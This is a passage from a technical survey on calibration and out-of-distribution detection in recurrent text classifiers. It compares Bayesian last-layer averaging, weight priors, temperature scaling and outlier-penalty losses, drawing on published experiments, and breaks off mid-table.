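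Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, observed the ReLU behaviour on data with known class probabilities. They drew points in a plane from two overlapping classes, with most points within 20 or 30 units of the centre, and tested classifiers at distances of about 100 and of 700 to 1,000. All the methods were reasonably well calibrated near the data. Far away, four methods based on ReLU networks mostly gave one class a probability of about 1. One of them was an ensemble of 20 separately trained networks, which usually agreed with one another, so comparing their predictions did not reveal that the inputs were unfamiliar. Evidential deep learning, which trains a network to output a Dirichlet distribution, gave noisier values of around 0.9 on one dataset. Grefsrud and colleagues did not test recurrent networks, and they warn against generalising beyond their three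 small synthetic datasets.

### The ceiling on a recurrent classifier's confidence

The theorem does not carry over directly to an LSTM or a GRU that reads text, because it requires inputs that can grow without limit, and text consists of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with a fixed vector. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly cover images either, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Even when the input is a sensor signal that can grow without limit, the hidden state stays bounded. In an LSTM, each entry of the hidden state is an output gate between 0 and 1 times a tanh between −1 and 1. In a GRU, each entry is a weighted average of its previous value and a new tanh value, so if it starts at zero it also stays between −1 and 1.

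This puts a ceiling on the confidence. With two classes, output weights w_1 and w_2, constants b_1 and b_2, and a final hidden state h, the gap is

s_1 − s_2 = Σ_i (w_1i − w_2i) h_i + (b_1 − b_2)

Because no h_i exceeds 1 in absolute value,

|s_1 − s_2| ≤ Σ_i |w_1i − w_2i| + |b_1 − b_2|

For a network with 128 hidden units, an average absolute weight difference of 0.1 and equal constants, the ceiling on the gap is 12.8, which allows a confidence of 99.9997%. A confidence of 98% requires a gap of only 3.9, less than a third of the ceiling. Lowering the ceiling enough to matter would also affect familiar inputs. To cap confidence at 90%, the average weight difference would have to fall to 0.017, and even the clearest film review could then not score above 90%.

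The gap can still be small if the terms of the sum cancel. If every weight difference had size 0.1 and every h_i were 1 or −1 with a random sign, the gap would typically be about 0.1 × √128, or 1.1, which gives a confidence of about 75%. But training tends to produce states whose entries all push towards the same class. Units that respond to the same evidence become correlated, so an unfamiliar text that changes one of them is likely to change many.

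Grefsrud and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh in feed-forward networks, which gives some idea of what bounded units achieve. Far from the data, the probabilities levelled off at around 0.8 instead of 1. However, on one dataset they varied wildly with the direction from the centre, and the uncertainty estimates improved only for some methods and some amounts of training data. Grefsrud and colleagues did not consider tanh a robust solution.

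### How unfamiliar text reaches a familiar state

The tanh function flattens out quickly, which is called saturation. Its value is 0.964 at 2, 0.995 at 3 and almost exactly 1 at 30. In a standard LSTM, the absolute value of a memory cell entry can grow by at most 1 per word, but it can still become large over a long text. Suppose an entry normally ends at 3 after a film review and reaches 30 after a long and very strange text. The strange text is easy to recognise from the memory cell, but with the same output gate, the hidden state differs by only half a percent. The final layer uses only the hidden state, so it receives almost none of the difference.

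Unfamiliar text can produce the same hidden state as familiar text even without extreme memory values. In a memory entry whose forget gate is 1, three words of a negative review, such as "slow", "dull" and "endless", might each add −0.8, for a total of −2.4 and a tanh of −0.98. Four words of a caption might each add −0.6 because they happened to occur more often in negative reviews. The total is also −2.4, so with the same output gate, this entry of the hidden state is the same for both texts. If the other entries also match, the classifier must give the caption the same probabilities as the review.

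Forgetting has a similar effect. With a forget gate of 0.9, only 0.5% of a memory entry survives 50 further words, so a long text on an unfamiliar subject can reach nearly the same state as a film review if both end with the same 50 words of ordinary complaint. Text classifiers also commonly replace every word outside their vocabulary with a single "unknown" vector, so two sentences that differ only in such words produce exactly the same states at every step.

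These mechanisms follow from the update equations, but the equations do not determine how often each one occurs in a trained network. The mechanisms suggest that a recurrent classifier can be overconfident on an unfamiliar input because its final state lies among the states of familiar texts. In the ReLU theorem, by contrast, the input causes overconfidence because it lies far outside the training data, even in the network's internal features.

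### Averaging over the weights

The simplest way to average over weights is to fix the recurrent weights and treat only the final layer as uncertain. For two classes, let the differences between the output weights follow a normal distribution. The logit gap for a given hidden state is then also normal, with some mean m and variance v, and the Bayesian prediction is the average of sigmoid(gap), where

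sigmoid(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g))

This average has no exact formula, but a good approximation exists. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, credit it to work from the early 1990s. It replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which has nearly the same shape after rescaling:

sigmoid(g) ≈ Φ(√(π/8) × g)

The average of Φ over a normal distribution has an exact formula, Φ(m / √(8/π + v)). Converting Φ back to a sigmoid gives

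p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

If the weight differences are independent and each has variance s², then v = s² × ‖h‖², where ‖h‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the hidden state. Take m = 6 and ‖h‖² = 64, which is what 128 units give if their squares average 0.5:

| Variance of each weight difference | v | The gap is divided by | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 1.87 | 0.96 |
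| 1 | 64 | 5.11 | 0.76 |

The square root acts as a temperature that can differ between inputs, so it can change how they rank by confidence even with two classes. The predicted class stays the same, because the corrected gap is zero exactly when m is zero. Under this approximation, averaging over a distribution centred on the trained weights therefore does not change accuracy in a two-class problem.

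The variances in the formula are those of the posterior, the distribution of the weights after training. The prior matters most in directions of the hidden state that training reviews rarely or never use, because the data do little to narrow down the weights there. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and training has reduced it to 0.05 in the directions that film reviews use. A review with m = 6 and ‖h‖² = 64, entirely in those directions, has v = 3.2 and a confidence of 0.98. A caption with the same m and ‖h‖², but with half of the squared length in unused directions, has v = 33.6 and a confidence of 0.83. A detector could tell the two apart by these confidences, whereas the single network gives both 0.998.

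Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, for two-class ReLU networks and with their approximation to the posterior, a larger prior variance lowers confidence on every input, including familiar ones, so a wider prior is not automatically better. As the variance goes to zero, confidence returns to its original level. They choose the variance to give accurate probabilities on familiar validation inputs and spread-out probabilities on random noise. They reject choosing it by the fit to ordinary validation data, because such data contain only inputs close to the training set. Their method calibrates the weight prior in a fairly literal sense, but it requires someone to decide what unfamiliar inputs look like.

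Their measurements on images show where the averaging helps most. They trained a convolutional network on ten classes of photographs (CIFAR-10), then treated only its last layer as uncertain. Each cell for unfamiliar inputs gives the average confidence and the AUROC:

| Test inputs | Single network | Temperature scaling | Averaging over the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar photographs | 97.1% | 95.4% | 92.8% |
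| House numbers | 62.5%; 0.958 | 54.6%; 0.961 | 45.9%; 0.964 |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 74.5%; 0.919 | 66.9%; 0.922 | 57.4%; 0.927 |
| Noise multiplied by 2,000 | 98.7%; 0.109 | 98.4%; 0.100 | 17.4%; 1.000 |

Averaging greatly changes the result on the enlarged noise but adds less than 0.01 to the AUROC on real photographs. The ReLU theorem describes the noise case, which has no counterpart in text, so the results on real photographs are probably a better guide to what last-layer averaging can do for a text classifier.

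The noise case also differs in a recurrent network, because an LSTM's hidden state cannot keep growing with distance from the data. In a ReLU network, both m and the square root of v grow in proportion to that distance, so the corrected gap approaches a fixed limit, which can still be high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds infinitely many features whose variance grows with the cube of the distance, which brings the confidence down to an even split. In an LSTM with 128 units, ‖h‖² is at most 128, so a variance of 1 per weight difference can divide the gap by at most 7.2.

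Last-layer averaging cannot distinguish an unfamiliar text from a familiar one if both have the same hidden state. Every draw of the output weights then gives both texts the same logits, so they have the same m, the same v and the same averaged probability. No choice of prior on the output weights can change this. If the hidden states are close but not identical, the averaged probabilities are also close.

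A prior on the recurrent weights can help in principle, because two texts that reach the same state with one set of weights may reach different states with another. For it to help, the program must run the whole sequence through the network for every draw of the weights, and the sampled networks must give different predictions for the unfamiliar text. Training such networks raises other problems, which are better discussed with the experiments on weight priors.

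### Which functions the prior favours

Whether plausible networks disagree far from the data depends on which functions they can represent and how probable the prior makes each one. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, illustrate this with a model that contains only two functions, g and h, which give different outputs for every input. Once there are enough data to identify g as the correct function, no uncertainty about the function remains, so the model is equally certain about familiar and unfamiliar inputs even though it has followed Bayes' rule. The argument does not depend on the architecture, so it also applies to recurrent networks.

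A Gaussian process makes the connection between prior and uncertainty explicit. It is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) sets the covariance between the values at two inputs. A common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which depends only on the distance between them:

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / (2l²))

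With one training input at distance d from x, a length scale l of 1 and measurement noise of variance 0.1, the variance of the function at x after training is

1 − exp(−d²) / 1.1

This uncertainty is 0.09 at the training input, 0.67 at distance 1 and 0.9999 at distance 3. It starts at its maximum everywhere, and each training input reduces it nearby. Henning and colleagues point out that the amount subtracted resembles a standard estimate of the input density p(x), which ordinary class probabilities do not include.

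Common neural networks imply other kernels. With suitable priors on its weights, a fully connected network with infinitely wide layers is equivalent to a Gaussian process, so researchers can compute its Bayesian predictions exactly and rule out approximation errors. Henning and colleagues did this for ReLU networks on simple regression problems. The resulting uncertainty followed the data less well than with the RBF kernel. The prior variance differed between inputs, and the kernel did not behave like a measure of distance. Networks of ordinary width gave similar results when the researchers approximated the posterior with a sampling method that requires much more computation.

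The last layer of a recurrent classifier has a comparable limitation. With independent normal priors of variance σ² on the weight differences, the covariance between the gaps for two hidden states h and h′ is σ² × (h · h′). This depends on the lengths of the states and the angle between them, not just the distance between them. The gap for a state halfway between zero and a typical review's state has a quarter of the variance of the review's gap, however unusual the halfway state is.

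*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) extends the analysis to the choice of weight prior. On a one-dimensional problem, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two normal priors, one of which gave the weights a smaller variance in wider layers. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainties away from the data differed greatly. A prior that works well on familiar inputs may therefore be unsuitable for unfamiliar ones. They also applied exact inference to pairs of handwritten digits, treated as a regression problem. In one comparison, a test digit had much higher uncertainty than a picture of clothing.

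Modellers can try to choose the functions they want and then construct a weight prior that favours them. According to D'Angelo and Henning, the available methods all require a set of inputs on which to enforce the desired behaviour. For a film-review classifier, that would mean listing the kinds of captions, recipes and news reports it might encounter, which is close to training on unfamiliar examples.

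The contrast between kernels also appears in the synthetic classification problem. Far from the data, Grefsrud and colleagues' Gaussian process with an RBF kernel gave each class a probability of about 0.5, whereas the ReLU networks gave one class a probability of about 1. On one dataset, the networks' probabilities in the sparse outer part of the data matched the true frequencies almost perfectly, so an even split was not always closer to the truth. But the networks had hardly any training data there, and the same extrapolation could just as easily have been wrong.

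The Gaussian process's prior was also hard to calibrate. Grefsrud and colleagues set the prior variance automatically from the training data. On a third dataset, where both classes had the same distribution, this variance shrank towards zero as they added data. The predicted probability stayed near 0.5, but the estimated uncertainty was almost zero everywhere.

Bayesian networks can still help with detection. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained image classifiers on at most 5,000 examples. With 5,000 handwritten digits, the entropy of the averaged prediction separated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.942, against 0.793 for the entropy of an ordinary network. With 5,000 photographs and networks pretrained on a larger collection, the advantage in detecting house numbers was much smaller,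 at 0.911 against 0.908. The epistemic part alone did worse there, at 0.790. The benefit varied with the data and the score, as one would expect if Bayesian averaging offers no general guarantee.

### Detection against generalisation

A prior that returns to an even split when data are scarce necessarily introduces some bias. Grefsrud and colleagues show this for a single unknown proportion. If s of N observations belong to class 1, and the prior is a two-class Dirichlet distribution with both parameters equal to α, the estimate is

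(s + α) / (N + 2α)

With no observations, the estimate is 0.5. After one observation of class 1, it is 0.67 for α = 1 and 0.52 for α = 10, while an estimate without a prior would be 1. With 900 of 1,000 observations in class 1, even α = 10 gives 0.892 instead of 0.9, so the bias is small when there is plenty of data. A classifier could use this formula for each input if it knew how many similar inputs it had been trained on, but knowing this would again require something like an estimate of p(x).

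D'Angelo and Henning argue that the conflict can be more fundamental, because good generalisation often comes from a prior that rules out most functions. They fitted a periodic curve with two Gaussian processes, one with an RBF kernel and the other with a kernel that favours periodic functions. The periodic prior had an average squared error of 0.014 on test data, compared with 0.029 for the RBF prior, although the errors varied considerably between runs. But the periodic prior extends the pattern confidently in both directions, so its uncertainty does not show where the data end. The RBF prior does not continue the pattern outside the data and becomes uncertain there, which is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

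The example concerns regression, and it shows that the two aims can conflict but not how often they do. Restaurant reviews pose the same problem for the film-review classifier. A prior that helps the network recognise rudeness in a waiter as well as in an usher should keep it confident on restaurant reviews. But a prior that lowers confidence with distance from the training data lowers it on both restaurant reviews and captions, unless the distance measure ignores a review's subject and still reflects whether the text contains an opinion. Experiments that measure accuracy and detection together are needed to determine how large this trade-off is in trained classifiers.

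### Priors that widen with distance

One proposal builds distance into the weight prior directly. An ordinary prior is the same for every input. Detommaso, Gasparin and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors*, instead give each weight θ a normal prior whose spread depends on the input x:

θ ~ Normal(0, (σ_0 + d(x))²)

d(x) = exp(φ) × min_i ‖P(x) − P(x_i)‖

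P(x) is the vector in the last hidden layer of the trained network, so d(x) is the scaled distance from the new input to its nearest training input x_i. The number φ sets how strongly the distance counts. In the earlier example, σ_0 = 0.32 gives a variance of 0.1, and a distance of 0.68 raises the variance to 1. If the posterior widened as much as the prior, the confidence would fall from 0.96 to 0.76.

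The distance is zero at the training inputs, so the prior there is ordinary and training proceeds as usual. For a new input, the program reuses weights drawn from the ordinary posterior, but gives more influence in the average to draws that are more probable under the widened prior. The user can therefore add the method to a Bayesian network after training, although Detommaso and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of reweighting can be unstable.

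Calibration means choosing φ so that the average prediction is as close as possible to equal class probabilities on a chosen set of inputs. If no unfamiliar examples are available, Detommaso and colleagues use validation inputs that the network misclassified, which in their data tended to lie further from the training set. This avoids inventing unfamiliar inputs, but it assumes that misclassified familiar inputs resemble those the classifier will later encounter.

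They tested the method on feed-forward image classifiers, starting each time from a Bayesian network with an ordinary prior:

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, ordinary prior | AUROC, distance-aware prior | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.703 | 0.997 | 89.66%, 89.66% |
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.879 | 0.963 | 96.62%, 96.57% |
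| Photographs, 10 classes | Photographs, 100 other classes | 0.907 | 0.910 | 95.24%, 95.24% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | House numbers | 0.967 | 0.952 | 95.24%, 95.24% |

The gains were large where the ordinary Bayesian network detected unfamiliar inputs poorly, and small or negative where it already did well. Accuracy hardly changed. An ensemble of ordinary networks was more accurate in all three settings, reaching 91.34% on clothing, for example, but it detected the digits less well, with an AUROC of 0.917.

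For a recurrent classifier, the obvious choice of P(x) is the final hidden state, but this brings back the problem of shared states. If a caption ends in the same state as a training review, its distance is zero and the prior does not widen. Detommaso and colleagues leave the effect of such "feature collapse" as an open question. Their definition also allows the distance to come from a separate model, such as an autoencoder, which compresses an input and learns to reconstruct it. Training it to reconstruct inputs encourages it to retain details such as the red jacket and the crossing, which a sentiment classifier can discard. However, this would require training a second network on the inputs, much like adding a separate model of p(x).

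## Experiments that rescale a trained network's outputs

Temperature scaling takes almost no effort to try. How much it has to correct depends on how recurrent classifiers behave without it. Most of the measurements date from 2016 to 2020, before pretrained transformers took over much of text classification, so the scores are outdated, but the networks are the kind this report covers.

### Recurrent classifiers without any correction

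Hendrycks and Gimpel tested several text classifiers, but only the Wall Street Journal tagger was recurrent. Their film-review classifier, which did well at detection, averaged the word vectors and ignored word order. The tagger is an LSTM with three layers of 128 units that reads each sentence in both directions. It mislabelled 3.7% of the words in familiar newspaper text. Its confidence separated correct tags from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.96, although it still averaged 71% on the wrong tags. Confidence was worse at separating newspaper text from other sources. It averaged 81% on tweets, with an AUROC of 0.80, and 93% on weblogs, with an AUROC of only 0.61. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the difference to style, since weblogs read more like newspaper text than tweets do.

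A second recurrent network in the same paper, a speech recogniser, did much better. At each time step it outputs probabilities for speech sounds and for a "blank" symbol that means no new sound. The network predicts blanks with high confidence at most steps, so Hendrycks and Gimpel first removed the blank's logit. This in effect set the blank's class prior to zero, and they report that it made normal and abnormal recordings easier to tell apart. Confidence separated clean recordings of English speech from recordings with any of eight kinds of added noise, such as trains and restaurants, with an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00. It separated English from Chinese speech with an AUROC of 0.85.

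The noise also more than doubled the recogniser's errors, which may be why its confidence fell so visibly. A feed-forward network in the same paper, which labels short frames of sound, had an error rate of 29.7% on the ordinary test data and 30.4% on distorted speech. The AUROC of its confidence ranged from 0.68 to 0.94 across the same eight noises. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the weaker detection to the small drop in accuracy. On this evidence, confidence depends more on how hard an input is to classify than on where it came from. A caption with a few words that lean towards "negative" may be easy to classify.

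Sentiment classifiers confirm the problem. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, trained a range of networks on short film reviews by critics and then fed them text from five other sources, including image captions. Two of the networks were LSTMs that differed only in their word vectors, which came from two standard collections, word2vec and GloVe. The table gives the AUROC of confidence:

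| Unfamiliar text | LSTM, word2vec | LSTM, GloVe | Convolutional network, GloVe | RoBERTa (pretrained transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Image captions (Multi30K) | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Translation data (WMT16) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
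| Average | 0.493 | 0.604 | 0.725 | 0.887 |

On average, the first LSTM did no better than guessing at telling unfamiliar texts from film reviews. On the RTE pairs, it was more confident about the unfamiliar text than about a film review in nearly two out of three comparisons. A detector based on its confidence would wrongly flag 92% of the film reviews (85% with GloVe) in order to catch 95% of the unfamiliar texts, while guessing would wrongly flag 95%. The scores on captions are close to the 0.585 scored by the GRU trained on film reviews in the earlier work on outlier exposure.

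Both LSTMs classified about 87% of familiar reviews correctly, slightly more than the convolutional networks, so low accuracy does not explain why the LSTMs were worse detectors. Pretraining probably explains some of RoBERTa's advantage, but Hendrycks and colleagues offer only partial explanations for it, and they did not test a pretrained recurrent network, which could have separated the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture.

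These tests measure detection. For calibration on unfamiliar inputs that do have a correct label, Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, provide figures for ESIM, a model that reads two sentences with bidirectional LSTMs and compares them word by word. They trained it on three tasks and tested each on a familiar set and on a set from another source. The first task asks whether one sentence follows from another, the second whether two sentences mean the same, and the third which of four continuations is most plausible. The results are averages over five training runs:

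| Familiar set, unfamiliar set | Test examples | Accuracy | ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI | 4,923; 4,907 | 88.3%; 60.9% | 1.33; 12.78 |
| Quora, Twitter | 20,217; 5,060 | 87.8%; 84.0% | 3.65; 8.38 |
| SWAG, HellaSWAG | 10,004; 5,021 | 52.1%; 32.1% | 7.01; 19.57 |

In the first row, ESIM is almost perfectly calibrated on familiar sentences (SNLI), but its ECE is nearly ten times as large on unfamiliar ones (MNLI). Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, so ESIM's average confidence was at least 87% on SNLI and at most 74% on MNLI. Its confidence therefore fell by 13 points or a little more, while its accuracy fell by 27.

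### One temperature for every input

Desai and Durrett applied temperature scaling only to their transformers, so they report no rescaled results for ESIM. The most direct test on a recurrent classifier is in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). Ovadia, Nado and colleagues trained an LSTM with 32 hidden units on ten of the 20 topics in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of discussion posts, and kept the first 250 words of each post. They used two kinds of unfamiliar text, posts from the other ten topics and random passages from a large language-modelling corpus, neither of which has a correct label among the trained topics. The LSTM correctly classified 95.5% of test posts on familiar topics.

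Temperature scaling did not noticeably raise the entropy of predictions on the held-out topics. Ovadia and colleagues show this in histograms and give no ECE or AUROC for the newsgroups, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A small effect is plausible because the temperature is fitted only on familiar posts, where a classifier that is right 95.5% of the time needs at most a modest correction. If the fitted temperature were 1.2, for example, a two-class confidence of 98% would fall only to 96%.

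Their other experiments measured the same weakness, but in feed-forward networks. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five strengths and computed the ECE for each of the 80 versions. In the advertising data, where the task was to predict clicks, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

| Data | ECE | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
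|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| Advertising clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |

A temperature fitted on familiar inputs can improve calibration on mildly altered ones, but it can also make calibration worse, as it did on the advertising data. On photographs, it removed more than half of the typical calibration error, but only about a third where the error was largest.

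Desai and Durrett's figures for RoBERTa suggest when it carries over. They report the best temperature for each familiar and each unfamiliar set, as well as the ECE on the unfamiliar set before and after scaling with the temperature from the familiar one:

| Familiar set, unfamiliar set | Best temperatures | ECE on the unfamiliar set, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, MNLI | 1.16; 1.25 | 3.62; 1.46 |
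| Quora, Twitter | 1.39; 2.79 | 9.55; 7.86 |
| SWAG, HellaSWAG | 1.10; 2.77 | 11.93; 11.22 |

Scaling removes more than half of the calibration error on the unfamiliar set when the best temperature for that set is close to the best one for the familiar set. It removes little when the best temperature for the unfamiliar set is two or three times as high, even though it reduced the ECE on all three familiar sets to below 0.9 points. A user who has only familiar data cannot tell which case applies. RoBERTa is a transformer, but the problem comes from fitting the temperature on familiar data rather than from the architecture, so there is no obvious reason why a recurrent network would avoid it.

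Temperature scaling can improve calibration much more when the temperature is fitted on labelled examples of the unfamiliar inputs. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, Shao, Yang and Ren (2020) trained a non-recurrent classifier on 18 newsgroup topics and tested it on a mixture in which three quarters of the documents came from two topics left out of training or from a collection of news stories. The classifier was right on only a third of the mixture. Fitting the temperature on 6,000 labelled documents from the mixture cut the ECE on 3,000 others from 40.7% to 7.5%. That temperature suits a setting in which most answers are wrong, and it would presumably make the classifier underconfident on familiar posts alone. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the familiar quarter of the mixture came from the classifier's own training set.

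Shao and colleagues then added a small network that takes the logits as input and outputs a probability for an extra class, meaning "the classifier is wrong". The simpler version lowered the ECE further, to 3.0%, and raised the AUROC for separating correct predictions from wrong ones to 0.910, from 0.855 with temperature scaling. They trained another version on posts with artificial typing and scanning errors, then adapted it with 520 labelled documents from the mixture, and it reached an ECE of 4.7%. The labels supply the examples of unfamiliar inputs that an ordinary "none of these" class lacks, but the extra network still cannot distinguish a caption from a film review if both produce the same logits.

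A lower ECE on unfamiliar inputs is also limited evidence of better calibration, because a system can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones, as with the classifier that always answers "negative" at 50%. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) reports that temperature scaling lowered the ECE of question-answering systems on familiar questions and on three other collections, but did not significantly improve MacroCE, a second measure of calibration, in any of these settings.

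A single temperature can improve detection only when there are more than two classes. A temperature of 1,000 improved detection with the LSTM of Gangal and colleagues, but it makes the class probabilities nearly equal, so the scaled confidence is useless as a probability of being right.

### Averaging compared with rescaling

Ovadia and colleagues compared temperature scaling on the newsgroup LSTM with several ways of averaging predictions. One was an ensemble of ten LSTMs trained separately from different random starting weights. Another used dropout, which sets a random 10% of units to zero, at prediction time as well as during training, and averaged five passes. Two methods that needed less computation applied randomness only to the last layer, one through dropout and the other through a learned distribution over the output weights. Learning a distribution over all the weights worked on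 small image tasks, but they found it difficult to get working on LSTMs.

To compare the methods, they mixed familiar posts with unfamiliar text, discarded every prediction below a confidence threshold and computed the accuracy of the rest. With equal numbers of familiar posts and outside passages, accepting every prediction gives an accuracy of about 48%, because every answer to an outside passage is wrong. If the confidence score is useful, accuracy should rise quickly with the threshold. The ensemble did clearly better on this test than the other methods, and it was the only one whose entropy was consistently higher on the held-out topics than on familiar posts. Most methods had their highest entropy on the outside passages, which suggests that new topics within the same kind of forum are harder to recognize as unfamiliar.

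Both last-layer methods did worse than the plain LSTM in this comparison because they gave more wrong answers with high confidence, especially on the outside passages. This is consistent with the theoretical limit on last-layer averaging, which cannot separate texts that share a hidden state. It does not prove that the limit is the cause, since the last-layer methods also did worse than a plain network on distorted photographs, where no recurrence is involved. The learned distribution over output weights nevertheless separated the entropies of familiar and unfamiliar text more distinctly than the plain LSTM did. Both findings can hold because entropy can rise for most unfamiliar texts while the classifier stays very confident on a minority, and those are the texts that pass a strict threshold.

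An ensemble of ten LSTMs takes ten times as much computation to train and run as a single LSTM, and ten times the storage, while temperature scaling adds only a short fitting step. In the image experiments, five networks gave most of the benefit. Ovadia and colleagues recommend ensembles based on their results across all datasets. The newsgroup result is consistent with that advice, but it comes from one small LSTM and is shown in plots without summary scores.

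### A temperature that depends on length

A single temperature also assumes that short and long texts need the same correction. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that half of a classifier's inputs are short excerpts with a logit gap of 1.5 and half are long ones with a gap of 4. The short ones are well calibrated and the long ones overconfident. The temperature that fits both groups best is about 1.5:

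| Excerpts | Correct | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 82% | 82% | 73% |
| Long | 90% | 98% | 93.5% |

"Best" here means the lowest log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Researchers usually fit temperatures by this measure. The fit lowers the log loss from 0.447 to 0.415 but raises the ECE from about 4 to about 6 percentage points, because it removes a few extreme mistakes on long excerpts but introduces a new error on short ones.

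Leathart and Polaczuk (2020), in *Temporal Probability Calibration*, found this pattern in a GRU. They were interested in classifiers that must answer before a sequence is complete, such as a website that suggests help articles while a user is still typing. Their correction multiplies the logits by a number that changes with the amount of text read:

g(t) = γ − α exp(−βt − s)

Here t is the number of words as a fraction of the longest text, and the four constants come from a fit on held-out data. The temperature is 1/g(t). When β is positive, g approaches γ as the text grows, rising if α is positive and falling if α is negative. As with a single temperature, accuracy does not change.

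The GRU had 256 units. For film reviews, which average 233 words, Leathart and Polaczuk used 20,000 reviews for training, 5,000 for calibration and 25,000 for testing. For food reviews, which average 85 words, the numbers were 450,000, 50,000 and 68,484. They cut each calibration and test review at five random points and averaged the results over ten training runs:

| Correction | Film reviews: log loss | Film reviews: ECE | Food reviews: log loss | Food reviews: ECE |
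|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.464 | 0.076 | 0.233 | 0.039 |
| One temperature | 0.458 | 0.089 | 0.229 | 0.047 |
| Temperature by length | 0.450 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.038 |

Rescaling the GRU's outputs with a single temperature improved the log loss but worsened the ECE on both datasets. A length-dependent temperature avoided the worse ECE but hardly improved on the uncorrected GRU, and the difference in ECE was not significant in Leathart and Polaczuk's own test. On food reviews, the ECE also varied more between runs than between methods. The evidence that a single temperature worsens the ECE is therefore stronger than the evidence that a length-dependent one improves it.

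The text length at which calibration was worst depended on the architecture. A network that averages word vectors and a transformer were worst calibrated on short excerpts, whereas the GRU gave cautious predictions after only a few words and became worse calibrated as the text grew. Leathart and Polaczuk suspect that the GRU loses information from the beginning of long reviews. Another possible explanation is that the logits simply grow with length. Their classifier uses the sum of the hidden states from all steps instead of the last hidden state alone, so an entry that stays between −1 and 1 at each word can reach 200 after 200 words, and the maximum possible confidence rises with every word. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

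The effect of temperature scaling also depends on which variable is used to fit the temperatures. Leathart and Polaczuk trained a smaller GRU to predict the winner of matches in the video game Counter-Strike from the rounds played so far, using 12,362 matches, 704 of them for testing. A separate temperature for each round lowered the ECE from 0.032 to 0.024, and a single temperature for all rounds lowered it to 0.029. Fitting temperatures by score difference raised the ECE to 0.045, although they had expected it to work better than fitting by round. This method gives a two-point lead the same temperature in the second round as just before the end of the match, when the lead is much stronger evidence of who will win.

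All the inputs in these tests are pieces of familiar sequences, so the results concern only calibration. A length-dependent temperature could still affect the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Even with only two classes, it can change which of two texts gets the higher confidence if their lengths differ, though not if they are the same length. This can make detection worse. If a GRU is overconfident on long reviews, the correction lowers its confidence on them but barely changes its confidence on a 12-word caption, so the caption seems more familiar relative to the reviews. The GRU's confidence on a long news report would fall along with its confidence on the reviews.

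## Experiments that train the network to fall back on a prior

If a caption and a negative film review reach the same hidden state, temperature scaling gives them the same prediction. Further training can separate them by changing the recurrent weights. Several methods therefore add a term to the training loss that pulls predictions towards a chosen distribution, the output prior, on inputs that contain little evidence about the class.

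### The extra term in the loss

Malinin (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment*, writes the loss as

L = E_familiar[−log p(y | x)] + γ × E_outlier[KL(U ‖ p(y | x′))]

E_familiar is an average over labelled training examples, so the left part is the ordinary training loss. E_outlier is an average over outliers x′, which stand in for the unfamiliar inputs that the classifier may meet later and need no labels. U gives all K classes equal probability, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here with the prediction as the reference distribution:

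KL(U ‖ p) = Σ_k (1/K) × log[(1/K) / p_k]

The divergence is zero for an even split and grows without limit as any class probability approaches zero. A caption that the classifier calls negative with 98% confidence has a divergence of 1.27, compared with 0.02 at 60% confidence. The weight γ sets how much the divergence counts in the loss relative to errors on familiar examples.

Up to a constant, the penalty equals the ordinary loss with each outlier assigned every label at equal weight. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) likewise treats a prior on a network's output as extra training data, but for regression and generative models. Because such a prior in principle needs extra data for every possible input, the method adds extra data only where training data are sparse.

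Some methods reverse the divergence and penalise KL(p ‖ U), which equals log K minus the entropy of the prediction. Both versions reach zero at an even split, but they pull on an overconfident network with very different force. The pull on a logit is the slope of the penalty with respect to it:

| Confidence on an outlier, two classes | Pull from KL(U ‖ p) | Pull from KL(p ‖ U) |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.48 | 0.076 |
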